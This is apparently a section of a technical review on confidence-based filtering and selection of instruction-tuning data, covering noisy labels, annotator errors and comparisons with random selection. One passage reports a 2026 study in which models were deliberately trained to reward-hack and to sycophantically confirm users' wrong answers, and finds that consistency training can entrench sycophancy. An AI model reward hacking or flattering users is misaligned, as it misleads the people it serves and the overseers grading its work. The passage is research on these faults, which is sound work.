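| Style or tone | Familiar content, including open-ended requests | Unfamiliar factual claims |
| Output format | Pairs whose content agrees with the model's answers, whatever their wording | Pairs whose content conflicts with a settled answer |
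| New skill | Difficult pairs, including those the model gets right only sometimes | Mismatched pairs and confident disagreements |
| New facts | Every pair that an outside source confirms | Pairs that the outside source contradicts |

If the goal is to teach style, unfamiliar facts add risk without benefit, because the developer can teach politeness or brevity with facts the model already knows. An ordinary confidence filter works best here, as long as it doesn't also remove open-ended requests.

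When the data is meant to teach a new format, the filter should compare only the content of the model's answer with the target. The base model may give the right answer in a sentence where the target uses a table, and a filter that penalises this difference would discard the pairs needed to teach the format.

Teaching a model a new skill requires examples of tasks it cannot yet do reliably, so a high cut-off is likely to remove the most useful pairs. The results for "maybe known" facts are consistent with this, although recalling a fact involves little skill.

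A confidence filter is the wrong tool for teaching new facts, because it removes the material the developer wants to teach. The developer needs an outside check that the facts are true and some way to protect the model's existing knowledge, such as self-distillation. Becker and colleagues recommend against fine-tuning for this purpose. They favour letting the model look facts up or continuing its pretraining on a larger body of text.

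### An experiment that would settle the question

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) is the closest test, because it varied the truth and the familiarity of training text separately. The researchers took text from Wikipedia articles or from the model itself and split it into claims. One filter kept claims that the article supported, and the other kept claims that a probe of the model's internal state predicted were true. The researchers kept the number of claims per training example equal across the main conditions, because shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors. The table gives the percentage of Mistral-7B's claims about new subjects that were supported after finetuning.

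| Source of text | Claims kept | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | Any | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia | Those the probe accepts | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| The model | Random | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| The model | Those the article supports | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| The model | Those the probe accepts | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

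The two Wikipedia rows are the most informative because the researchers treat every claim from the articles as correct, so removing errors cannot explain the probe's gains of 7 to 30 points. Gemma and Llama-2 also improved in every comparison the researchers could run. On the model's own text, the probe did better than the check against the article, even though the probe let through more false claims.

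This is good evidence that familiarity has a large effect of its own, at least on factual writing. But the probe's training labels came from the outside checker, so it may detect more than belief. The text also contains few of the kind of errors a noisy dataset would add, such as a false date for an event familiar to the model.

A full test would fill all four cells of the table at the start of this section. A developer could take 10,000 questions with verified answers, half of them known to the base model and half unknown, and corrupt 1,000 targets in each half. The wrong answers should be plausible, such as another real county, so that neither length nor format gives them away. The developer would then train one model on everything and others after removing 1,000 pairs of a single type:

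- wrong targets for known facts
- wrong targets for unknown facts
- right targets for unknown facts
- right targets for known facts
- pairs chosen at random
- pairs with the lowest confidence scores

Each version would need several training runs, tested both at the best stopping point and after long training. The tests should cover other known facts as well as general requests.

If removing right but unknown pairs helped as much as removing wrong and unknown ones, the benefit in that half of the data would come from removing unfamiliar pairs rather than errors. The forgetting account predicts this equal benefit for other known facts, because its formula doesn't include whether a response is true. It also predicts that a wrong target for a known fact will do the most damage to that fact, since a name overlaps completely with itself. Comparing the last version with the others would show how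 much of a confidence filter's benefit comes from each source.

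## Does the method catch the errors found in real datasets?

Most tests of confidence filtering use errors that researchers planted at random, such as the swapped targets and random sentences in CLEAR's experiment. These errors are easy to find because they are unrelated to the prompt. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the target comes from another pair, the model's own answers will almost never match that target.

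Real mistakes are more likely to match the model's own. An annotator who gets the capital of Australia wrong will probably write "Sydney", and so will a model that gets it wrong. Other targets were once right but are now outdated. Sweden became NATO's 32nd member in 2024, so a model whose training text ends in 2023 may accept a target of 31 members and reject one of 32. Popular misconceptions appear both in annotators' answers and in the model's training text. If a related model wrote the targets, it probably learned many of the same mistakes.

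*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on planted and natural errors. The planted errors came from HaluEval, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. The natural errors came from RAGTruth and the paper's own benchmark, TRIVIA+, in which models made errors while trying to answer questions about a supplied text. The usual scores depend partly on how common errors are, so the table gives the share of wrong answers that each detector flagged, followed by the share of right answers it flagged. Both are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

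| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 99% / under 1% | 70% / 9% | 77% / 30% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86% / 12% | 92% / 73% | 73% / 23% |
| Language model as judge | 87% / 24% | 86% / 20% | 82% / 29% |

SelfCheckGPT, the closest of these to observed consistency, worked well on planted errors, but on RAGTruth it did little better than flagging everything. The fine-tuned detector also did much better on planted errors, perhaps because answers written to be wrong have a recognisable style. But the judge, which just reads the text and the answer, did about as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval. Tests on planted errors therefore overstate the performance of some detectors much more than others.

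### What Cleanlab found in Dolly

The best-known use of the method on natural errors is an audit of databricks-dolly-15k, 15,000 pairs written by more than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks. In *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, He, Garg and Mueller (2024) scored the pairs with the Trustworthy Language Model, Cleanlab's commercial successor to BSDetector. The scorer is a general pretrained model, so the audit does not test whether a base model can clean its own training data.

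The lowest-scoring pairs had several kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The capital of Brazil is Rio de Janeiro | 0.008 |
| Misread passage | Names a skater born in 1960 as the oldest person in a list that includes a footballer born in 1958 | 0.008 |
| False premise | Names the magazine where Alex Prager was director of photography, a job the passage gives to Kathy Ryan | 0.064 |
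| Truncated prompt | Asks for superheroes to be sorted by publisher, but the names are in the response | 0.173 |
| Spelling | "Irag" for Iraq | 0.038 |

These mistakes are better evidence than random swaps because people made them, and several are plausible. Rio was Brazil's capital until 1960, so that target may be an outdated fact. However, the change is so old that almost any model will have learned the new answer, which is not true of a change from last year.

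Two other examples show why a person should look at low-scoring pairs before acting on them. The answer that Santos-Dumont invented the airplane scored 0.00075, the lowest of the audit's examples. Most English-language sources credit the Wright brothers, but many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont, and a confidence score cannot distinguish a minority view from a mistake. He et al. list another response, which sorts animals into mammals and reptiles, as a spelling error because it has "snack" for "snake". But the response also makes the worse error of calling cockroaches and caterpillars reptiles, which correcting the spelling would not fix.

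The audit is a company's demonstration of its own product. It gives selected examples but does not report what share of the low-scoring pairs were bad, how many bad pairs scored high, or whether a model trained on the cleaned data did better. All the scores and a filtered dataset were published, so other researchers could measure these things.

Cleanlab's later tutorial, *Discover Bad Data/Responses in any LLM/Human-Written Dataset*, suggests that the ranking separates bad answers from good ones less well than the audit's examples imply. It scores a small subset of Dolly and gives the Rio answer 0.417 instead of 0.008. Two answers with no evident error score lower. One explains why dogs are better than cats for their owners' health (0.383), and the other sorts tasks by how hard a ten-year-old would find them (0.402). Any cut-off that removes the Rio answer also removes both. Cleanlab probably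 changed the underlying model or settings between the two pages, so a cut-off chosen with one version may not suit another.

Handshake, a career network that supplies people to create AI training data, has since bought Cleanlab. Northcutt announced the sale on 28 January in *Letter from the CEO* (2026) and wrote that the company's open-source package for finding data errors would stay available. The letter does not mention the future of the hosted scorer. Cleanlab's help page *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* still offers it, but the page is undated, so it is weak evidence that the scorer is still available. Developers can also run the scorer themselves with the code in Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), which has a permissive licence.

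### How annotator errors differ from random flips

TRIVIA+ allows a more direct comparison of human and random errors. Its labels record whether a model's answer contains a hallucination, rather than giving a target response, but many of the label errors come from people. A single annotator was correct about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six votes per sentence and used the majority vote as the clean label.

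They then made 15% of the labels wrong in three ways. Random flips can reverse any label. "Dissenting label" noise replaces labels with randomly chosen votes that the majority overruled. "Dissenting worker" noise restores all of one annotator's overruled votes, adding more annotators if needed to reach 15%. Another set contains labels written by a language model, 74.9% of which were correct.

One of the detectors was a language model with three worked examples in its prompt. If its accuracy is $a$ against the clean labels and $b$ against the noisy ones, and a share $\nu$ of the noisy labels is wrong, then the share of wrong labels that the detector disputes is

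$$\frac{a - b + \nu}{2\nu}.$$

For random flips, $a = 0.738$, $b = 0.656$ and $\nu = 0.15$, which gives 77%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Source of the wrong labels | Labels that are wrong | Wrong labels the detector disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 15% | 77% |
| Dissenting labels | 15% | 68% |
| Dissenting workers | 15% | 57% |
| A language model | 25% | 12% |

A filter built on this detector would miss 23% of the random errors and 43% of the errors from dissenting annotators. Annotators are most often overruled on hard examples, where the detector also makes more mistakes.

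The labels in the last row appear to come from the same model as the detector, run without the three worked examples. The detector repeated 88% of the errors in those labels. Deleting the labels it flagged would have removed more correct labels than incorrect ones.

Annotator errors are harder to find than random ones, but they are not necessarily more harmful. When Chen and colleagues trained the Mistral detector on noisy labels, its F1 score fell from 66.3 to 63.1 with random flips and to 63.2 or 63.8 with annotator errors. This result does not support the claim in their introduction that annotator errors hinder detection significantly more than random ones.

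Errors that cluster on one topic are even harder to catch. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, mislabelled short web-search texts at random, by a rule that relabels examples from one topic as another fixed topic, or in dense groups of similar examples. They trained a BERT classifier on the noisy data, removed the 20% of examples whose labels it was least confident in, and trained again.

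| Errors | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| By rule | 82.5% | 87.4% |
| Clustered | 79.4% | 78.0% |

Clustered errors did the most harm, and filtering did not undo it. When similar examples all have the same wrong label, a model can learn that label as the rule and become confident in it. Random errors did the least harm, and losing good examples to the filter apparently did more harm than the errors had. On film reviews, though, filtering improved results by 0.7 to 1.4 points with every type of error.

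CLEAR avoids part of the clustering problem because it scores the pairs before the model trains on them. This does not help if the model has already learned the same error in pretraining.

### Errors that the model makes itself

In reinforcement learning, the harm from a wrong answer in the data depends on whether the model can produce that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, some with wrong reference answers. They called a wrong answer "inactive" if the model was unlikely to write it and "active" if the model had generated it during training.

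The difference comes from how the training works. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward $r_k$ of 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training then strengthens or weakens each solution according to its advantage,

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) If none of eight solutions matches an inactive wrong answer, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one solution matches an active wrong answer, its advantage is about +2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each, even if they are correct.

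The table gives average scores in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks in other subjects.

| Wrong answers | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

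Active errors did more harm in all ten comparisons, although the gap in mathematics was below 2 points at the middle three noise rates. Before training, the model scored 24.8% in mathematics and 27.7% elsewhere, and it did worse than this after training with 90% active errors.

This result does not carry over directly to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from every target, including those it could not have written itself. Improbable wrong targets may even do more harm there, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found for emergent misalignment. But active errors are a problem for a confidence filter in any kind of training, because some of the model's samples will support them.

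An active error can still be found, because the model only has to produce the wrong answer sometimes and its most common answer may be right. When half the reference answers were wrong in this way, the most common answer was right for over 60% of the problems after the early phase of training. Yang and colleagues used the most common answers to replace suspect references, which raised the average mathematics score from 35.5% to 41.9%. Errors become much harder to find when the model gives the wrong answer most of the time.

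### A misconception shared with the annotators

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs about popular misconceptions, such as the idea that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows. (The usual explanation is that old glassmaking methods left panes uneven.) Annotators gave the misconception in 60 of the targets and the right answer in the other 40.

If the base model has also learned the same misconceptions, a wrong target can score about 0.97 and a right one about 0.06. The filter would then keep the wrong target and delete the right one.

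The model may not repeat the misconception every time. Let $h$ be the share of prompts on which it does, and assume that it otherwise gives the right answer and that the filter deletes every target that disagrees with it. Then the ratio of wrong targets to right ones changes by a simple factor:

$$\left(\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}}\right)_{\text{after}} = \left(\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}}\right)_{\text{before}} \times \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

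With $h = 0.8$, the filter keeps 48 of the 60 wrong targets and 8 of the 40 right ones, so noise among these pairs rises from 60% to 86%. Noise rises whenever $h$ is above one half, even if most annotators were right. For example, if only 10 of the 100 targets had been wrong, noise would have risen from 10% to 31%.

The developer could easily miss this, because the dataset as a whole gets cleaner. Suppose the dataset has another 900 pairs, 10% of which are wrong, and the filter removes 80% of the wrong pairs and 10% of the right ones.

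| Pairs | Number before | Noise before | Number after | Noise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 100 | 60% | 56 | 86% |
| Everything else | 900 | 10% | 747 | 2% |
| Whole dataset | 1,000 | 15% | 803 | 8% |

Total noise falls by almost half, but 48 of the 66 wrong targets that remain concern misconceptions.

### Repeated scoring and retraining

A developer might fine-tune on the filtered pairs, score them again with the new model, and repeat. In the example, suppose the new model gives the misconception on 86% of the relevant prompts, the same share as in its training data. The second round would then leave about 41 wrong targets, and the number of right ones would have fallen from 40 to 8 to about 1, while the model became more confident each time.

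By the same arithmetic, filtering reduces the noise when the model is usually right. If 10% of targets are wrong and the model repeats the error on 20% of prompts, one round cuts the noise to 2.7%, and later rounds cut it further. Repeated filtering therefore increases the share of whichever answer the model already gives more often.

Real models also memorise their training pairs, so a second round of scoring may miss errors that it would have caught in unseen data. The developer can avoid this by splitting the data in two, as Ye and colleagues did, or by returning to the original base model for every round. Also rescoring the deleted pairs would allow the developer to restore good ones.

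Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested a related risk. They first fine-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways:

- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem
- emergent misalignment
- reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews

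They then trained each model further with one of seven methods meant to make it more consistent with itself. In five of these, the model generated its own training responses. For example, one method kept the most probable of three responses, and another kept a response only if it agreed with the model's answer in a different format. The other two methods trained the model to react the same way to a prompt with or without a misleading cue.

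Under the five methods that generate responses, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% and usually got worse. The reviews showed no clear trend. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit, whereas reward hacking takes many different forms. Sycophancy increased mostly in models without earlier instruction tuning. In Llama 3.1, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

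They also trained models on a single response to each prompt, with no selection or revision. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy hardly changed. Keeping the most probable response raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its response raised it by 7.8. Selection and revision therefore seem to cause the increase in sycophancy, and training on the model's own text explains much of the improvement on other measures.

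The models in this experiment trained on their own responses, whereas a filter for human data chooses among targets that people wrote, which limits how far the data can drift towards the model's habits. The researchers also deliberately gave the models faults and ran only one round. The study therefore shows that selecting for agreement can strengthen a stable fault, but it doesn't measure how fast errors build up when a developer filters the same dataset repeatedly.

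### Checking what the filter deletes

The most direct check is to examine a random sample of deleted pairs. In the misconception example, the filter deletes 197 pairs, of which 113 are good, so a sample of 50 would contain about 29 good ones. This would show the developer that the filter deletes a lot of good data, and sorting the sample by topic might show where it goes wrong. But a sample this size can easily miss a small problem. If a misconception accounts for 1% of deletions, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 300.

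Auditing only the deleted pairs misses wrong targets that the filter kept, and these may have the highest scores. The developer should also sample high-scoring pairs. Auditors may share the annotators' misconceptions, so they need a reliable reference for both samples.

Scoring the data with an unrelated model is cheaper and can reveal some correlated errors. The fine-tuned Mistral detector flagged about 58% of the wrong labels that a language model gave TRIVIA+, while the detector that closely resembled the labeller flagged 12%. This comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues may have used different cut-offs for the clean and noisy labels. Mistral had also trained on clean human labels, which may have helped more than its independence from the labeller did.

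An outside scorer does not guarantee independence. When Africa and Mani selected responses with a separate reward model, sycophancy still increased. Two models from different companies may also have learned the same misconception from the same websites. Using a second model to choose which pairs a person should check is therefore safer than deleting pairs based on its scores alone. A good place to start is with pairs that the model rejects even though several annotators gave the same answer, since either the annotators share a mistake or the filter would delete a correction.

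## Does it beat other selection methods and random choice?

A developer who wants a smaller dataset can pick pairs at random, which takes almost no work and keeps the original mix of topics. A scoring method is worth using only if it does better. In CLEAR's experiment, the confidence filter beat a random half of the data by 18.6 points on SQuAD, but researchers had deliberately added the errors to that data. Most comparisons of other selection methods with random choice use ordinary datasets, and the methods do much less well in them.

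### Certainty about a rating

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SelectIT*, also use a model's uncertainty to choose training pairs, but it is uncertainty about a rating. The model reads a pair and a prompt asking for a score from 1 to $K$, where $K$ is 5. SelectIT takes the probability $P'_k$ of each possible score, rescaled so that the five add up to 1, and picks the most probable score, $S^{base}$. It then multiplies this score by the average gap between its probability and the others:

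$$S^{token} = S^{base} \times \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lvert P'_i - P'_{S^{base}}\rvert .$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the formula simplifies to $S^{base}(Kp-1)/(K-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen score. The multiplier is 1 if the model gives the chosen score a probability of 1, and 0 if it gives all five scores the same probability.

The model repeats this with five differently worded rating prompts. SelectIT averages the results and lowers the average if they vary:

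$$S^{sent} = \frac{\text{mean}(S^{token})}{1+\alpha\,\text{std}(S^{token})},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Finally, it combines several models, weighting each by its number of parameters $\theta_j$:

$$S^{model} = \sum_j \frac{\theta_j}{\sum_i \theta_i}\,S^{sent}_j .$$

Liu and colleagues used the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the 70B model had 78% of the weight in the scores. The scores used to select the 7B model's training data therefore came mostly from a model ten times its size, although Liu and colleagues present the method as needing no outside resources.

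They scored the 52,000 pairs of Alpaca-GPT4 and kept the top 20%. Llama-2-7B averaged 36.5 on six benchmarks after training on these pairs, compared with 34.3 after training on all of them. The 13B model averaged 47.7, compared with 45.2. The best rival methods in the same table reached 35.9 with the 7B model and 46.4 with the 13B model.

A high SelectIT score does not mean that the response is probably right. If the model's most likely rating for one pair is 5, with a probability of 0.4, the pair's token score is $5 \times (2-1)/4 = 1.25$. If the model gives another pair a 2 with a probability of 0.9, the score is $2 \times (4.5-1)/4 = 1.75$. The pair that the model is almost sure is poor therefore outranks the one it considers most likely excellent. In BSDetector, by contrast, a confident rejection lowers the score. SelectIT also never compares the target with the model's own answers. A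 model could confidently give "It opened in 1923" a 4 for being clear and relevant, without working out when the bridge opened.

The main results in *SelectIT* have no random subset for comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) included a random subset in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*. They used each of several methods to choose 10,000 pairs from each of three datasets, and fine-tuned two already instruction-tuned models. The table gives the average scores for reasoning, knowledge and coding over five training runs. Superfiltering uses a small model to measure instruction-following difficulty and keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

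| Model and dataset | All pairs | Random | SelectIT | Superfiltering | Answer divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 49.6 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, CoT | 40.2 | 38.7 | 36.9 | 44.0 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WizardLM | 63.3 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |
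| Qwen2.5-7B, CoT | 59.4 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.2 | 62.7 |

SelectIT did worse than random choice in all six cases, including the two on Alpaca-GPT4, the dataset that Liu and colleagues used. Li and colleagues ran it with default settings, so tuning might have helped. For Qwen, training on 10,000 random pairs also beat training on the full dataset every time. A method can therefore beat training on the full dataset, as SelectIT did in its original test, just because it makes the dataset smaller.

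### Keeping the prompts that a model answers inconsistently

Li and colleagues' own method is close to the reverse of a consistency filter. The model answers each prompt five times at temperature 1.4, and the method turns each answer into a vector $v_k$ of length 1 that represents its meaning. The spread of the answers is

$$D = 1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five vectors. A second number, $I$, is the share of the variation that lies outside its main direction. It is near 0 if the answers differ in only one respect. The final score is $0.6D + 0.4I$. The method sorts prompts into 1,000 groups by topic and keeps those with the most varied answers in each.

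This gave the best average in all six cases. Training on the lowest-ranked pairs instead gave very poor results. On Alpaca-GPT4, Llama-3 scored 37.9 with the lowest-ranked 10,000 and 46.1 with a random set. A confidence filter tends to favour low-ranked pairs, since a target can agree with all the samples only if the samples agree with one another. But the divergence score does not take the target into account, so it cannot distinguish a hard prompt with a good response from one with a bad response.

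The method is also sensitive to changes in its design. With 500 or 2,000 topic groups instead of 1,000, the score fell from 50.9 to about 46, the same as for random choice. With $D$ or $I$ alone, it fell to about 44. The published settings may therefore work better on these benchmarks than on a new dataset.

### Chasing Random

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested whether the success of selection methods carries over from one setting to another. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pairs from four datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, FLAN and Evol. They compared four methods with random samples:

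- AlpaGasus, in which GPT-3.5 rates each pair from 1 to 5
- the longest responses
- Cherry, which selects by instruction-following difficulty
- DEITA, which uses a trained quality scorer and skips pairs too similar to those it has already chosen

On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares two models' responses, only DEITA consistently beat random samples, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% as the number of pairs rose from 5,000 to 10,000. On Dolly, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 pairs and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who relied on a small pilot would have picked the wrong method for the larger set.

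The ranking also depended on the test. Win rates on AlpacaEval had little correlation with scores on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, and the correlation was almost negative with the largest budget. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model recognises the response that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on either the selected or the random subsets.

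Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the pairs that no method had chosen. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most tests. The methods evidently find useful pairs, but a random sample of the full dataset contains enough of them to do about as well.

Selection often cost more than it saved. Training on all 52,000 Alpaca pairs took two hours on eight rented GPUs and cost $15.60. Cherry took over 14 hours and cost $111 before any training on the chosen pairs, and DEITA took over four hours and cost $34. Cherry cost more than full training on all four datasets, and DEITA on three. AlpaGasus cost less than full training on all four, at $13 for Alpaca.

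### Larger pools and later methods

LLaMA-7B was already old in 2024, and datasets of this size are small by industry standards. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used pools of up to 5.8 million pairs in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. In their first experiment, they chose 10,000 pairs for each of seven tasks and trained Llama-2-7B on each set. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

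| Pairs selected | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Highest instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Most similar to the target task (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

All three methods that use the model's loss did worse than random choice, and a larger pool made them worse still. A larger pool probably contains more extreme examples, and the pairs with the highest loss are likely to include a lot of nonsense. With the larger pool, difficulty-based selection beat random choice on AlpacaEval, scoring 44.6 against 29.0, but it scored only 46.6 on SQuAD, against 78.0 for random choice.

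RDS+ beat random choice by a wide margin because it had more information. It needs tens to hundreds of sample questions and answers from the target task. It represents these and every candidate pair by the model's internal state, and keeps the candidates most similar to the samples. This selects for relevance but doesn't check whether a response is correct. RDS+ also beat a human-curated mixture when Ivison and colleagues used it to choose 326,000 pairs for all seven tasks at once. When they counted the computation used for selection, RDS+ overtook random choice only once they selected hundreds of thousands of pairs.

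Several later methods also beat random samples. *H-MSAE* (2026) chose 50,000 of the 939,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 dataset by quality and by coverage of different concepts. Models trained on this selection beat those trained on random samples and on the full dataset at three model sizes. But random choice still does well in some comparisons. In *Support or Magnitude?* (2026), which compared six methods on about 100,000 Tülu 3 pairs, random choice came second on two benchmarks with Qwen2-1.5B. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), combining top-scoring examples with an equal number of random ones beat using top-scoring examples alone in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups.

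Some selection methods beat random choice, but few do so reliably. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the seven older methods beat it in 28 of 42 cases, and only Superfiltering beat it in all six of its cases. The clearest gains come from methods that have examples of the target task or that spread their choices across topics. None of these studies tested BSDetector or CLEAR, so they are only indirect evidence against confidence filtering.

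### Whether noise changes the verdict

The analogy is weakest for noisy data. A random sample of an ordinary instruction dataset works well because most pairs are acceptable and many are redundant, but a random half of a badly corrupted dataset is about as noisy as the whole.

With an AUROC of 0.77, a median cut reduces noise from 20% to 8%, as calculated earlier. By the same method, it reduces noise in a cleaner dataset from 2% to 0.6%, a drop of only 1.4 percentage points. The filter still discards nearly half the good pairs, including many of the difficult ones, and losing them could easily cancel that small benefit.

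The earlier experiments roughly fit this picture, since filters clearly beat random removal on planted errors but not on a strong model's own errors in mathematics. So the conclusion of *Chasing Random* probably holds for datasets with few errors but not for those with many obvious ones. No one seems to have compared confidence, difficulty and random choice on the same instruction data at several noise levels, so it is unclear at what level the conclusion stops holding.

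Li and colleagues say that their method gains most on noisier datasets such as CoT. Their table supports this only for Llama-3, which gained 4.9 points over training on all of CoT and 2.2 to 3.7 points on the other two datasets. For Qwen, the gain was smallest on CoT, at 3.3 points, compared with 4.3 and 5.0 on the other two.

Difficulty-based methods could do worse on noisy data than on clean data, because a mismatched target makes a pair look difficult and a cut-off at a difficulty of 1 won't remove every such pair.

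### Gradients, tokens and annotators

Three methods from 2026 use other evidence to decide what a model should learn from.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, look at how training on a pair changes a model. They attach five adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to a frozen GPT-2 and train them on the whole dataset. For each pair they record the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the pair pushes the weights to change. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be its average size in the first and second passes over the data, and $V_2$ its variance across the five adapters in the second. The score is

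$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1} \times \frac{1}{V_2},$$

apart from tiny constants that prevent division by zero. A pair scores well if the adapters learn it quickly and respond to it alike. If the average gradient falls from 10 to 4 and the variance is 0.5, then $u = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2$. If it falls only from 10 to 9 and the variance is 2, then $u = 0.05$.

Only the second factor depends on the scale of the gradients. Halving every gradient for a pair cuts their variance to a quarter and makes the pair's score four times as high. The method therefore favours pairs with small gradients, although Yuan and colleagues designed the first factor to keep scale from mattering.

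Yuan and colleagues selected 5, 10 or 15% of Alpaca or Alpaca-GPT4 and trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When other language models judged the responses, the models trained on these selections matched or beat those trained on both random samples and Superfiltering's selections in 19 of 24 cases. People also compared models trained on 10% of the data with models trained on all of it. The models trained on 10% won 44 comparisons and lost 37 on Alpaca, and won 49 and lost 43 on Alpaca-GPT4. With 100 prompts each, these results are close to a draw, but it is still useful to get similar results from a tenth of the data. The researchers added no errors to the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score would find wrong targets. A consistent error, such as the same wrong format in thousands of responses, could be easy to learn and score well.

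Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, keep every pair but exclude some tokens of the target from the loss. Their method, XTF, drops a token if any of three conditions holds:

- the base model pays unusually little attention to it
- the base model already predicts it with a probability above 95%
- its meaning is far from the subject of the dataset

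On school mathematics, XTF averaged 45.7% accuracy over ten combinations of model and training method, compared with 37.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 41.4% for a filter that removed whole pairs. On biomedical questions, XTF averaged 37.1%, compared with 30.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.4% for the whole-pair filter.

XTF treats tokens that teach little as noise, and these are almost the opposite of wrong targets. If the year in "It opened in 1923" is wrong, XTF might drop "It opened in" as predictable and leave only the wrong year to learn from. Its biomedical baselines are also suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.9% before training and 13.6% after ordinary full fine-tuning, although guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. In RobustFT's experiments, the untuned model scored 72.0% on the same dataset. Some of XTF's gain may therefore come from getting models to answer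 in a usable form.

The third method deals with wrong labels directly. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while they train the model. They assume that annotator $i$ gives the label that the model would predict with probability $\beta_i$ and otherwise guesses at random among $K$ options:

$$P(\tilde{y} \mid x, i) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}.$$

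Here $\tilde{y}$ is the recorded label, $x$ is the prompt and $P_\theta$ is the model's prediction. Training adjusts the model and every $\beta_i$ together, without any verified labels. Differentiating the loss shows that each label's influence on the model has a weight of

$$w = \frac{\beta_i P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{\beta_i P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x) + (1-\beta_i)/K}.$$

Suppose there are four options and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05. REALM gives the label a weight of 0.64 if the annotator's reliability is $\beta_i = 0.9$, but only 0.02 if it is $\beta_i = 0.1$. A confidence filter would treat the two labels alike. REALM can keep a surprising label from a reliable annotator, so it partly addresses the problem of correct but unfamiliar targets.

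Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Flan-T5 models with up to 780 million parameters. When each comment had a single label marking whether it was a personal attack, the middle-sized model's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. REALM came first in all 12 tests on three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, but made almost no difference on a fourth dataset whose annotators were uniformly good. With simulated errors, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations.

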